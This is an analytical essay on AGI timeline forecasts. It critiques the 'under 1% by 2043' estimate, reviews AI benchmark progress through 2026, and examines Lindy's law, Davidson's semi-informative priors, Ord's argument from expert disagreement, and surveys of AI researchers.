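Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated a less than 1% chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They took this to mean under $25 an hour, with systems already deployed at scale. They listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

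| Condition, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
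| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

Multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions almost guarantees a low answer, as the two authors admit. The geometric mean of their probabilities is 58%. Someone more optimistic, who gave every condition a 79% chance, would still get only 10% overall, and reaching even odds would take 93% for each condition.

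Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. If two events each have a 50% chance of happening, the chance of both is 25% if they are independent, but 50% if they always happen together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they took account of this. For example, they assume that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's does, but would also face more danger of war, because a country that was falling behind might attack.

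It's less clear that they adjusted enough for the amount of computation AGI needs, which affects both the 16% and the 46%. If each system needs little computation, it is cheap to run and we don't need enormous numbers of new factories. So once we assume running costs have fallen below $25 an hour, expanding production should look much easier. Raising the 46% to 90% for this reason roughly doubles the final answer, to 0.8%.

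The 16% depends on an unusually high estimate of the brain's computation, 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. Cotra's central figure was 10^15 FLOP/s, at least a hundred thousand times lower. With her figure, the estimated gap of about five orders of magnitude between today's chips and the brain would disappear. Assigning a 90% probability to each of the two computing conditions would then bring the total to 4.4%.

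The list also excludes, by definition, AI that transforms science while working entirely through computers. Such AI would fail the robot condition but would still count as transformative by many other definitions, including Ord's. Dropping that condition as well raises the total to about 7%, almost twenty times the original estimate, without changing the assumptions about algorithms, learning or outside disruption. "Under 1%" is much too confident, but 2043 remains an unlikely date on the remaining assumptions.

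Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% estimate for transformative AGI by 2043 is little evidence of a long stall. They thought it more likely than not that researchers would have the algorithms by then, and they expected substantially higher odds after that year. A forecaster could accept their estimate and still have a median of 2060.

### What progress up to late 2026 rules out

Several tests designed to be hard for deep learning did not stay hard for long, which suggests that deep learning has not already stalled. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that by September, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with a harness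 that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in its context. Better external memory apparently made up for some of what the model could not learn with its parameters frozen.

AI improved almost as quickly at advanced mathematics. The best score on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the problems.

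METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, the measure used in Cotra's January forecast. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025. METR later found that its modelling assumptions had inflated the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so they cannot show whether the trend has since continued, sped up or slowed down. Employers would also normally require a success rate far higher than 50%.

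AI agents still often need human help with longer tasks. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These findings fit the argument that current systems do best where someone can specify the task and check the answer.

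The record shows that progress had not stopped by 2025, but it doesn't rule out a later stall before the threshold. Someone who expects such a stall would also have predicted rapid progress up to now.

The benchmark results should still change the probability of a stall, by an amount that depends on where the forecaster expected it. Suppose a forecaster gave a 50% chance to a stall at some task length between one minute and 100,000 minutes, which is most of a working year, and spread that probability evenly over the five orders of magnitude. Systems have now reached about 1,000 minutes, so they have passed three of the five without stalling, and the chance of a stall falls from 50% to 29%. But if the forecaster had always expected the stall at jobs of several months, where people depend most on continual learning, the chance stays at 50%. Bouchard's argument is closer to this second case,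 so the benchmark results count against it less than they would in the first.

### How quickly a new paradigm could arrive

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs will fail, but disputes that AGI must then be far away. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he asks how much of the current approach researchers would have to replace. LeCun thinks AGI may still come from deep learning, while Marcus expects deep learning to be combined with something else. Alexander therefore looks at how long ago the field made its last comparable advances. Transformers are nine years old, and he dates modern deep learning to 2010.

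He turns these ages into forecasts with Lindy's law, the rule that something that has lasted *T* years should last about another *T*. In his version, the chance of waiting more than *x* further years is *T*/(*T* + *x*). For an advance as big as the transformer, this gives a 25% chance of one arriving within three years and a median wait of nine years. For one as big as deep learning, it gives a 25% chance within about five years and a median wait of sixteen. His companion post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, recommends the law as a default under true ignorance.

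The same formula gives an 8% chance of waiting more than a century for another advance like the transformer, and a 14% chance for another like deep learning. If the replacement has to be as fundamental as multi-layer networks, which Alexander dates to 1967, the median wait is 59 years. His argument works well against the claim that a new paradigm must be a long way off, but it leaves open the possibility that one is.

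The law is also a crude tool here. In 2018, when the transformer was a year old, it would have implied even odds of an equally big advance by 2019. Alexander has better reasons for expecting a short delay. There are far more AI researchers than before, and AI systems may soon do research too. Companies already own the computing power that a new method would need, whereas most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT was spent scaling up. He also thinks the leading laboratories have plenty of alternative ideas that they have no reason to risk money on while LLMs keep improving. If scaling stopped producing gains, he expects there would be a few months of confusion while the laboratories tried these ideas, and then progress would resume from where it had left off.

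A few months seems optimistic. Smaller laboratories that can't afford to compete on scale already have every reason to try unusual methods, as do university researchers. If an existing idea were clearly good enough, there is a fair chance that someone would have noticed. The best counterargument is that some methods only show their value at large scale, as neural networks did.

Alexander's list of landmarks puts 43 years between the multi-layer network and modern deep learning. Researchers had the basic idea throughout that period but lacked the data and computing power to make it work well. Bergal dates the widespread use of graphics chips for neural networks to about 2012, and cites an estimate by their maker, Nvidia, of a 35-fold improvement on at least one task. Today's researchers have much more data and computing power, so a new idea that mainly needed computation would probably catch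 on faster, though these resources would not help in the same way with an idea that nobody has had yet.

During those decades AI also went through two "winters", periods when disappointing results led funders to withdraw. One began in the mid-1970s, after critical assessments such as James Lighthill's 1973 report for a British research council. Another began in the late 1980s, when expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, failed to meet their buyers' expectations. Both show that the field can lose money and researchers just when it needs new ideas. Bergal described how this could happen again. Investors pay for AI because it automates tasks, so if neural networks ran out of easy tasks to automate before they became general, investors could stop funding them.

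A drop in research effort could turn a short delay into a very long one. Suppose today's level of effort gives an 8% chance each year of finding the missing idea. The median wait would then be about eight years. If nine-tenths of the effort disappeared and the yearly chance fell in proportion, to 0.8%, the median wait would be about 86 years. The search for ideas could slow down even if investors kept paying for more computing power.

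A fall that deep and long would be worse than any in the field's history. Neither AI winter lasted twenty years, and today's systems already do useful work that customers would keep paying for. A stall of ten or thirty years has some precedent. For a stall to last centuries, either research would have to stay depressed for generations, or the missing idea would have to be much harder to find than any of the advances on Alexander's list. The critics haven't given much reason to expect either, though nobody can say how hard the missing idea will be to find while it remains unknown.

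## The view that the record of past failure justifies a long tail

A forecaster can give AGI timelines a long tail without any opinion about what today's systems lack. Researchers have tried to build AGI since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and seventy years later they have not succeeded. Perhaps this record and some general knowledge of how long hard projects take are enough to put a lot of probability on AGI arriving after 2100.

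Tom Davidson worked this idea out in detail in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, which also published Cotra's report. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one message a year giving the number of AI researchers, the computation they used and whether AGI exists yet. He asks what probability this person should assign to AGI arriving by a given date. He uses the usual definition of AGI, but adds that it must cost no more than a human doing the same work.

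### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of *N* days so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely before any observations. After *N* sunrises, the probability of another is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). We get the same answer by adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of days with a sunrise.

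Each year is a trial at reaching AGI, and every trial so far has failed. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). When we multiply the chances of failure over the following *m* years, most of the terms cancel, and the chance of still having no AGI is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1 + *m*). The 64 failed years up to 2020 give a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Seventy failed years give a 49% chance that there will still be no AGI in 2100.

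This rule gives a median wait of *n* + 1 years, so it is almost identical to Lindy's law, which Scott Alexander applied to the nine years since the transformer. Counting the seventy years since Dartmouth gives a median wait of 71 years. The main disagreement is about which past years are informative.

Davidson thinks Laplace's rule starts out far too optimistic. At the time of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. The results also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. With two-year trials the chance of success in the first decade is 83%, and with one-month trials it is 99%.

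The second problem mostly goes away with time. After seventy years of failure, yearly and monthly trials both give about a 49% chance of no AGI by 2100. But Laplace's rule is still too optimistic, because it bases doubt only on past failures and leaves out our knowledge that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. We shouldn't expect it to come down in another month, because most buildings last much longer. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, a page on a personal wiki, replies that we should use what we know about other buildings, but that someone who had never seen one could reasonably guess another month. That's fair, but we do know about other research projects.

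### A lower starting probability

In Davidson's more general version, the forecaster chooses four inputs. The first-trial probability, *p*₁, is the chance of success in the first trial. The number of virtual successes, *v*, controls how quickly failures lower that chance. The forecaster must also decide when to start counting failures and what counts as a trial. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next trial is

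1 / (1/*p*₁ + *n*/*v*)

Laplace's rule sets *p*₁ to 1/2 and *v* to 1. Setting *p*₁ to 1/300 and *v* to 1 is like having already watched 300 years of effort that produced one success. Each real failure adds one to the denominator of the estimated probability.

The choice of *v* reflects how sure the forecaster is about the starting probability. If the yearly chance starts at 1/100, a hundred years of failure lower it to 1/200 when *v* is 1, to 1/110 when *v* is 10, and to 1/1,100 when *v* is 0.1. Davidson finds the updates for 10 and 0.1 unreasonable. A century of failure is somewhat surprising if the yearly chance was 1%, so it should change the estimate, but not by a factor of eleven. He prefers values of *v* between 0.5 and 1.

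When *v* is 1, choosing the first-trial probability, *p*₁, amounts to choosing the project's median time to success, as someone should have estimated it in 1956. For example, a value of 1/300 implies an even chance of success within the first 299 years.

For example, if *p*₁ = 1/300, *v* = 1 and seventy years have passed without success, the chance of success next year is 1/370, and the chance of still having no AGI after *m* more years is 369/(369 + *m*). That chance is 83% after 74 years (in 2100), 65% after 200 years and 27% after 1,000 years.

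### How much the failures contribute

These figures look like strong support for a long tail, but very little of it comes from the seventy years of failure. The same formula shows what the forecaster would have believed before any failures:

| First-trial probability | No AGI in the first 74 years, as seen in 1956 | No AGI in the next 74 years, after 70 failures | No AGI in the next 1,000 years, after 70 failures |
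|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1% | 49% | 7% |
| 1/100 | 57% | 70% | 14% |
| 1/300 | 80% | 83% | 27% |
| 1/1,000 | 93% | 94% | 52% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, seventy years of failure raise the chance of another 74 years without success by only three percentage points. Someone who expected the project to take centuries learns almost nothing from those failures. Someone who started with Laplace's optimism learns a great deal from them, but ends up giving the long tail the lowest probability in the table.

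Davidson similarly thinks the record of failure can't justify a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036. In his framework, anyone who gives a much lower probability must have thought, before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Evidence about other hard projects

The case for a long tail therefore depends mainly on the first-trial probability. Davidson favours values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He based this range on four reference classes, or groups of comparable cases:

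| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
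| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class, he listed eleven past advances, which took a median of 75 years. The third class is a check against absurd results, because if the same method gave every ambitious technology a high chance, it would predict far more breakthroughs each decade than anyone should expect.

Mathematical conjectures are the reference class with the best data. AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture has roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. If that rate stayed constant, half would be solved within about 118 years and 5% would still be open after 500. Davidson gives this class little weight because he doubts that proving a theorem resembles building AGI.

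He calls all of these arguments fairly weak, and they are especially weak as evidence about the tail. A list of successful technologies leaves out every unfinished project, and he tried to allow for this bias in his cautious estimate. Modern scientific fields are also too young to show how often such a project takes 500 years.

Davidson's reviewers suggested immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon as alternative comparisons for AGI. These ambitions are older and have longer records of failure. People did eventually reach the moon, but a forecaster who thinks AGI belongs on this list should have a much heavier tail. But most experts think AGI is possible, and the human brain already shows that general intelligence can exist, while there is no comparable evidence for teleportation.

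### Counting researchers and computation

A calendar year is a crude unit because the amount of research in a year can change enormously. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in all the AI research ever done, measured in researcher-years. He used a standard economic model in which technology improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *δLA*^*φ*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, *δ* is a constant, and *φ* measures how much earlier discoveries help or hinder later ones. If *φ* is below 1, *A* grows in proportion to *R*^(1/(1−*φ*)), where *R* is the total research done so far. With *φ* = 0.5, for instance, *A* grows as *R*², so 1% more research always improves the technology by about 2%. Davidson then assumes that each 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

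If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, this definition gives the same number of trials every year. He assumed that a typical field grows by 4.3% a year and that AI research was growing by about 11%, so AI gets more trials a year than a typical field. This raises his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. His third definition of a trial, a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run, raises it to 15%, partly because some versions start the count much later.

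For his overall estimate, he gave each of the three definitions a starting weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights to account for the failure to build AGI by 2020.

| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight on "impossible" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

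Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2050 at about 11%. He gives a probability of 80% that AGI arrives after 2100 or never, compared with 22% in Cotra's model. Davidson intends these estimates as a starting point to be revised in light of other evidence, so the 80% is not his considered forecast.

Counting researchers can also produce a very long tail. In one of his calculations, the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. The chance of no AGI is 56% after 1,200 years of effort and still 41% after 1.2 million years. It falls so slowly because, once the workforce stops growing, each doubling of total research takes about twice as long as the one before.

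This result depends heavily on extrapolating the economic model to a period with no data. It also assumes that people do the research. If AI systems that fall short of AGI could do much of it, research effort could keep growing after the number of human researchers levelled off.

### Why an uncertain hazard makes the tail heavy

The long tail in the calendar-year version has a different cause. Compare the earlier illustration with a constant hazard of 1/370, which gives the same chance of success next year:

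| Further years without AGI | Uncertain hazard | Constant hazard of 1/370 |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 83% | 82% |
| 200 | 65% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 7% |

The two forecasts agree about this century, but after a thousand years without AGI, their yearly chances of it differ by a factor of about four. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard is certain that the yearly chance is 1/370 and keeps that estimate however long AGI fails to arrive. If the hazard is uncertain, the true chance might be 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000. At 1 in 50, AGI would almost certainly arrive within a few centuries, so a thousand years of failure would leave mainly the very low values plausible, and the forecaster's estimate would fall to 1/1,370.

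Davidson rejects constant hazards because it would be strange to think AGI as likely in the next year after 10,000 years of failure as after four. The weight of the tail depends on *v*. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years of effort is 3% when *v* is 1 and 12% when *v* is 0.5. It is hard to see what evidence we could use to choose the right value.

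Even a small starting weight on "impossible" eventually dominates if the failures continue. If we add a 10% weight to the illustration, it rises to only 12% after seventy failed years, but would reach 79% after another 10,000. The weight rises much faster for someone who started out optimistic. Davidson found that the failures up to 2020 raise a starting weight of 20% to 23% if the first-trial probability is 1/300, and to 67% if it is 1/10. He took this as a reason to avoid first-trial probabilities above 1/20.

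### A stall as one of two possibilities

A simpler model has only two possible hazards. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives a 20% chance to a stall, in which AGI has a 1% chance of arriving each year, and an 80% chance to no stall, in which the yearly chance is 15%. These numbers are invented, but they represent a common view that AGI will probably come soon but might take a very long time.

| Years without AGI | Chance of getting this far without AGI | Probability of a stall | Chance of AGI in the next year |
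|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 12% |
| 10 | 34% | 53% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 19% | 84% | 3% |
| 74 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% | 1% |

The median wait is about six years, yet there is nearly a one in ten chance that AGI has not arrived by 2100. Almost all of that chance comes from the possibility of a stall, because 74 years of failure would be extremely unlikely if the chance of success were 15% a year. Each failed year makes a stall more probable, since failure is more likely in a stall. The probability of a stall followed by ten failed years is 0.2 × 0.99^10 = 0.181, and the probability of the alternative followed by ten failed years is 0.8 × 0.85^10 = 0.157. After ten failed years, the probability of a stall has therefore risen from 20% to 0.181/0.338, or 53%.

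This mixture gives little weight to waits of many centuries. If the hazard during a stall is fixed at 1%, the total chance of a thousand-year wait is under 0.001%. If that hazard is itself uncertain, starting at 1% with *v* = 1, the chance is about 1.8%. To give such long waits more than negligible weight, a forecaster must be unsure how deep a stall would be, as well as whether one will happen.

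In this model, the probability of a stall depends heavily on when the forecaster starts counting failures. The forecaster above started in 2026. If someone had held the same 20% and 80% weights in 2020 and counted every year since then as a failed trial, their probability of a stall would now be 38%. It would be 68% if they had started around 2012, when neural networks began to run widely on graphics chips, and more than 99.9% if they had started in 1956.

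The choice depends on whether the yearly chance was ever as high as 15% in the earlier period. It's hard to believe that it was in 1970, when researchers lacked both the computing power and the methods. They were almost certain to fail either way, so their failure is weak evidence about the next twenty years. The years since 2020 are more relevant, but there are only six of them.

Davidson also considered later starting dates, including 2000. Based on an estimate by his colleague Joe Carlsmith, that is roughly when a billion dollars could first buy machines as fast as the human brain. Later starts make little difference at Davidson's central estimate for the first-trial probability, 1/300. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 then raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance rises from 8.9% to 12%. Someone who expected a slow project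 would have learned little from the early failures, so ignoring them changes the forecast little.

### Whether a "first trial" means anything

No one in 1956 made an attempt that could have produced AGI, so it may seem meaningless to ask how likely research was to succeed in its first year. Yet the model gives that year the highest chance of success. Research also doesn't look like a series of independent attempts with the same chance of success, because people build on what they learned before.

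Davidson agrees that the picture is unrealistic. One of his answers is to drop the trials and treat the formula as a direct statement about how long AGI will take. A first-trial probability of 1/300 then means a median of 299 years and a certain shape of tail. This seems mathematically right to me, though it also shows how much of the result is a judgement about the median.

He also built models in which AGI needs several separate achievements. In these models, success is very unlikely at first, becomes more likely for some decades and then slowly becomes less likely. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years at about 25%. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% with one achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The estimate changes little because the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are still missing, and it might be only one.

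If we knew what was still missing, the forecast could change a lot. If three independent achievements were missing in 2020, applying Laplace's rule to each lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 0.8%, and the chance by 2120 from 61% to 22%. A list of missing abilities, like those that critics of deep learning have drawn up, can therefore support a longer wait far better than the record of failure alone. But because the calculation assumes the achievements are independent, it would give no reason to expect the last three to be easier even if researchers had already completed 997 out of 1,000.

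### What the isolated forecaster doesn't know

The person in isolation is told that AGI does not exist, but not what AI can do. This omission is especially odd in the computation version. By Epoch AI's estimates, training compute grew by 1% about 740 times in succession between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Each increase counts as a failed trial, just as it would if the larger models had been no better than the smaller ones.

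Davidson deliberately left out this evidence and says people should rely less on his results the more they trust other evidence. He noted that expert surveys and Cotra's model both gave higher probabilities for the coming decades. But he also thought the systems of 2020 were too far from AGI for it to arrive within a few years. Assuming no AGI by 2025 lowers his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

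Evidence about progress can easily outweigh a starting point like this. Suppose someone accepts his 20% for AGI by 2100, which is odds of one to four, and thinks the progress since 2020 was ten times as likely if AGI is coming this century as it would be otherwise. The odds become ten to four, and the probability rises to 71%. The factor of ten is only an example, and someone who thinks the abilities AI still lacks are of a different kind might put it near one. The choice of factor would matter far more than whether the first-trial probability was 1/200 or 1/400.

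The framework also cannot handle a firm upper bound on compute. If a forecaster knows that AGI takes more than 10^20 FLOP and is 90% sure that 10^40 is enough, the formula gives a better than even chance of AGI by 10^23 FLOP, a level that GPT-3 had already passed. Because the formula always has a long tail, it can put 90% of the probability below 10^40 only by placing most of it near the low end of the range.

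For people who accept such a bound, Davidson recommends spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude. In his example, 80% covers the twenty orders of magnitude from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP, at 4% each, and 20% lies above evolution's total. If runs of 10^27 FLOP have failed, the next factor of ten has a 4/76, or 5%, chance of being enough. If runs of 10^40 FLOP have failed, the last factor of ten below evolution's total has a 4/24, or 17%, chance. Failure raises the next step's chance of success under this model, whereas it lowers it under Laplace's rule, because the forecaster believes that compute up to evolution's total would probably be enough.

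### Averaging the forecasts

Davidson combines several versions of his model into a single distribution by taking a weighted average. This is enough for choosing the action with the best average outcome. It can mislead someone who wants to avoid a serious mistake, because an average of 8% could come from many forecasts of 8% or from a mixture of 1% and 18%.

Suppose five forecasts deserve equal weight, and only one of them is that AI will arrive soon. Preparing now means a loss of 1 unit, and being unprepared if AI arrives soon means a loss of 3. Waiting has the smaller average loss, at 3/5 of a unit. But if AI does arrive soon, waiting loses 2 more than preparing would have, whereas preparing unnecessarily loses only 1. Someone who wants to minimise their largest possible regret should therefore prepare. To make that choice, they need the separate forecasts as well as the average.

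## The view that expert disagreement calls for a broad distribution

Toby Ord bases his long tail on expert disagreement rather than on a formal prior like Davidson's. Well-informed people give very different dates for transformative AI and still disagree after years of new evidence. In his essay for Forethought, he argues that anyone who settles on a narrow range of years must think some of their peers are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly than they do. Between two equally well-informed people, each has a 50% chance of being the one who sees it more clearly. These peers also come from different fields, and no single person is in a good position to judge all of their evidence.

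He adds that many of these people hold wide distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is one of the best-known advocates of short timelines. Ord reports that Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gives only a 27% chance that it will do so by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves 10% on either side, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

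In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but all three distributions peaked early, had a long tail toward later dates, and overlapped a great deal. Ord thinks averaging the three would be a reasonable approach. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier.

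Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. The interval extends proportionally further on the late side, since its late end is more than eight times his median wait of about 12 years, while that wait is four times the early end. His numbers imply that transformative AI, if it has not already arrived, has an average chance of arriving of about 6% a year until 2038 and about 2% a year over the following 88 years.

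*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80000_Hours, 2026) reports the same median from a July 2026 interview with Ord and gives his reasons for thinking AGI could be more than a decade away. AI keeps going from weak to near-perfect scores on new benchmarks, but there may be one more layer of ability to master, or ten. Even if METR's trend in task length continues exactly, nobody knows what length corresponds to AGI. Growth in computation came partly from companies spending more and redirecting existing chip capacity, which can't go on indefinitely. If scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the mid-2030s, Ord thinks AGI may need new concepts. He also said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

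These reasons matter because disagreement alone doesn't produce a tail as long as Ord's. If we average the forecasts of someone who expects AGI around 2027 and someone who expects it around 2045, the result spreads probability across the years between but puts hardly any after 2100. A long tail has to come from the probability that each forecaster already gives to late dates.

In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He leaves the other 25% for later dates because he could be fundamentally wrong about everything, because dramatic things rarely happen as a rule of thumb, and because some smart people expect very slow change. The probability he gives to late dates is thus mostly residual, like Cotra's last 10%.

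### What AI researchers say

Ord's examples are a handful of people who forecast AI as a large part of their work. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed a much larger group four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading venues.

They asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some researchers said when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others said when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups were to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The years with a 50% chance were:

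| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the last round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so they predate all the progress of the past year and a half. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

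The gap between the last two columns is hard to defend. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every, or nearly every, occupation. Yet researchers expected machines to reach the occupations milestone 69 years after the tasks milestone when asked in 2023, and 56 years after it when asked in 2024. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to date the automation of four particular jobs and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first may well have made them more cautious.

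Even the form of the answer made a large difference. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arrival. The others gave the chance of arrival within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

A third method, Hanson's extrapolation from past progress, gave a median of 19 years in 2023. Researchers in a single survey therefore expected human-level performance in about 19, 24 or 93 years, depending on the question. A forecaster who defers to "what researchers think" still has to choose among these numbers, and the choice matters more than the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 that attracted attention.

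### How much of the far tail comes from the curve

Three answers per person do not make a probability distribution. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers, a curve with two adjustable numbers whose density at a wait of *t* years is proportional to

*t*^(*k*−1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*)

where *k* sets the shape and *θ* the scale. They then averaged everyone's curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement.

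The choice of curve hardly affects the median, but it can determine the far tail. Take a respondent who gives a 20% chance within 20 years and 50% within 50 years. A gamma curve can match both answers exactly. So can a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the wait follows the familiar bell shape:

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 | Within 50 | Still nothing after 200 | Still nothing after 500 |
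|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 9% | 20% | 50% | 3% | Under 0.01% |
| Lognormal | 7% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1.7% |

If this person's third answer was 8% within ten years, both curves fit the respondent's answers about equally well, but the probabilities they give for a 500-year wait differ by a factor of about 200. This is because the gamma curve's hazard rate settles at a constant level, here about 2% a year, while the lognormal's eventually falls towards zero. Fitting a gamma curve therefore assumes, for late dates, the kind of constant hazard that Davidson rejected.

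For people who gave chances for fixed years, everything beyond the last year they considered, usually 50 years ahead, is extrapolated. Only the last 10% of the probability is extrapolated for people who gave a 90% date. A gamma curve also eventually rises to 100%, so it cannot represent the view that AI may never reach the level in question.

In Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 25% of the 80 who replied said superintelligence would never arrive, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, only 3.9% said AGI was impossible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Both samples are small and superintelligence is harder to reach than AGI, so the difference is poor evidence of a trend.

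The far tail of an averaged forecast can come mostly from a small minority of forecasters. Suppose nine people give a 2% chance that the wait for AI will last beyond 2100, and a tenth person gives 40%. The average is 5.8%, with more than two-thirds of it coming from the tenth person, while the median is 2%. Whether to listen to such a minority depends on their arguments.

### What a conditional forecast hides

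The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI that outperforms even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such AI existed. If it does arrive by then, the median expert's median arrival year is 2050.

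The summary "experts expect AGI in 2050" leaves out the 20% of cases in which AGI does not arrive this century. With those cases included, the chance of arrival by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall median is later, at the point where the distribution conditional on arrival this century reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8 = 0.625).

We can't tell from these two numbers which year that is. If the probability after 2050 is spread evenly up to 2100, it's about 2062. If it tapers steadily to nothing in 2100, it's about 2057. With the even spread, a conditional median of 2050 is compatible with very different forecasts:

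| Chance of AGI by 2100 | Chance by 2050 | Overall median |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 48% | 2053 |
| 80% | 40% | 2062 |
| 60% | 30% | 2083 |
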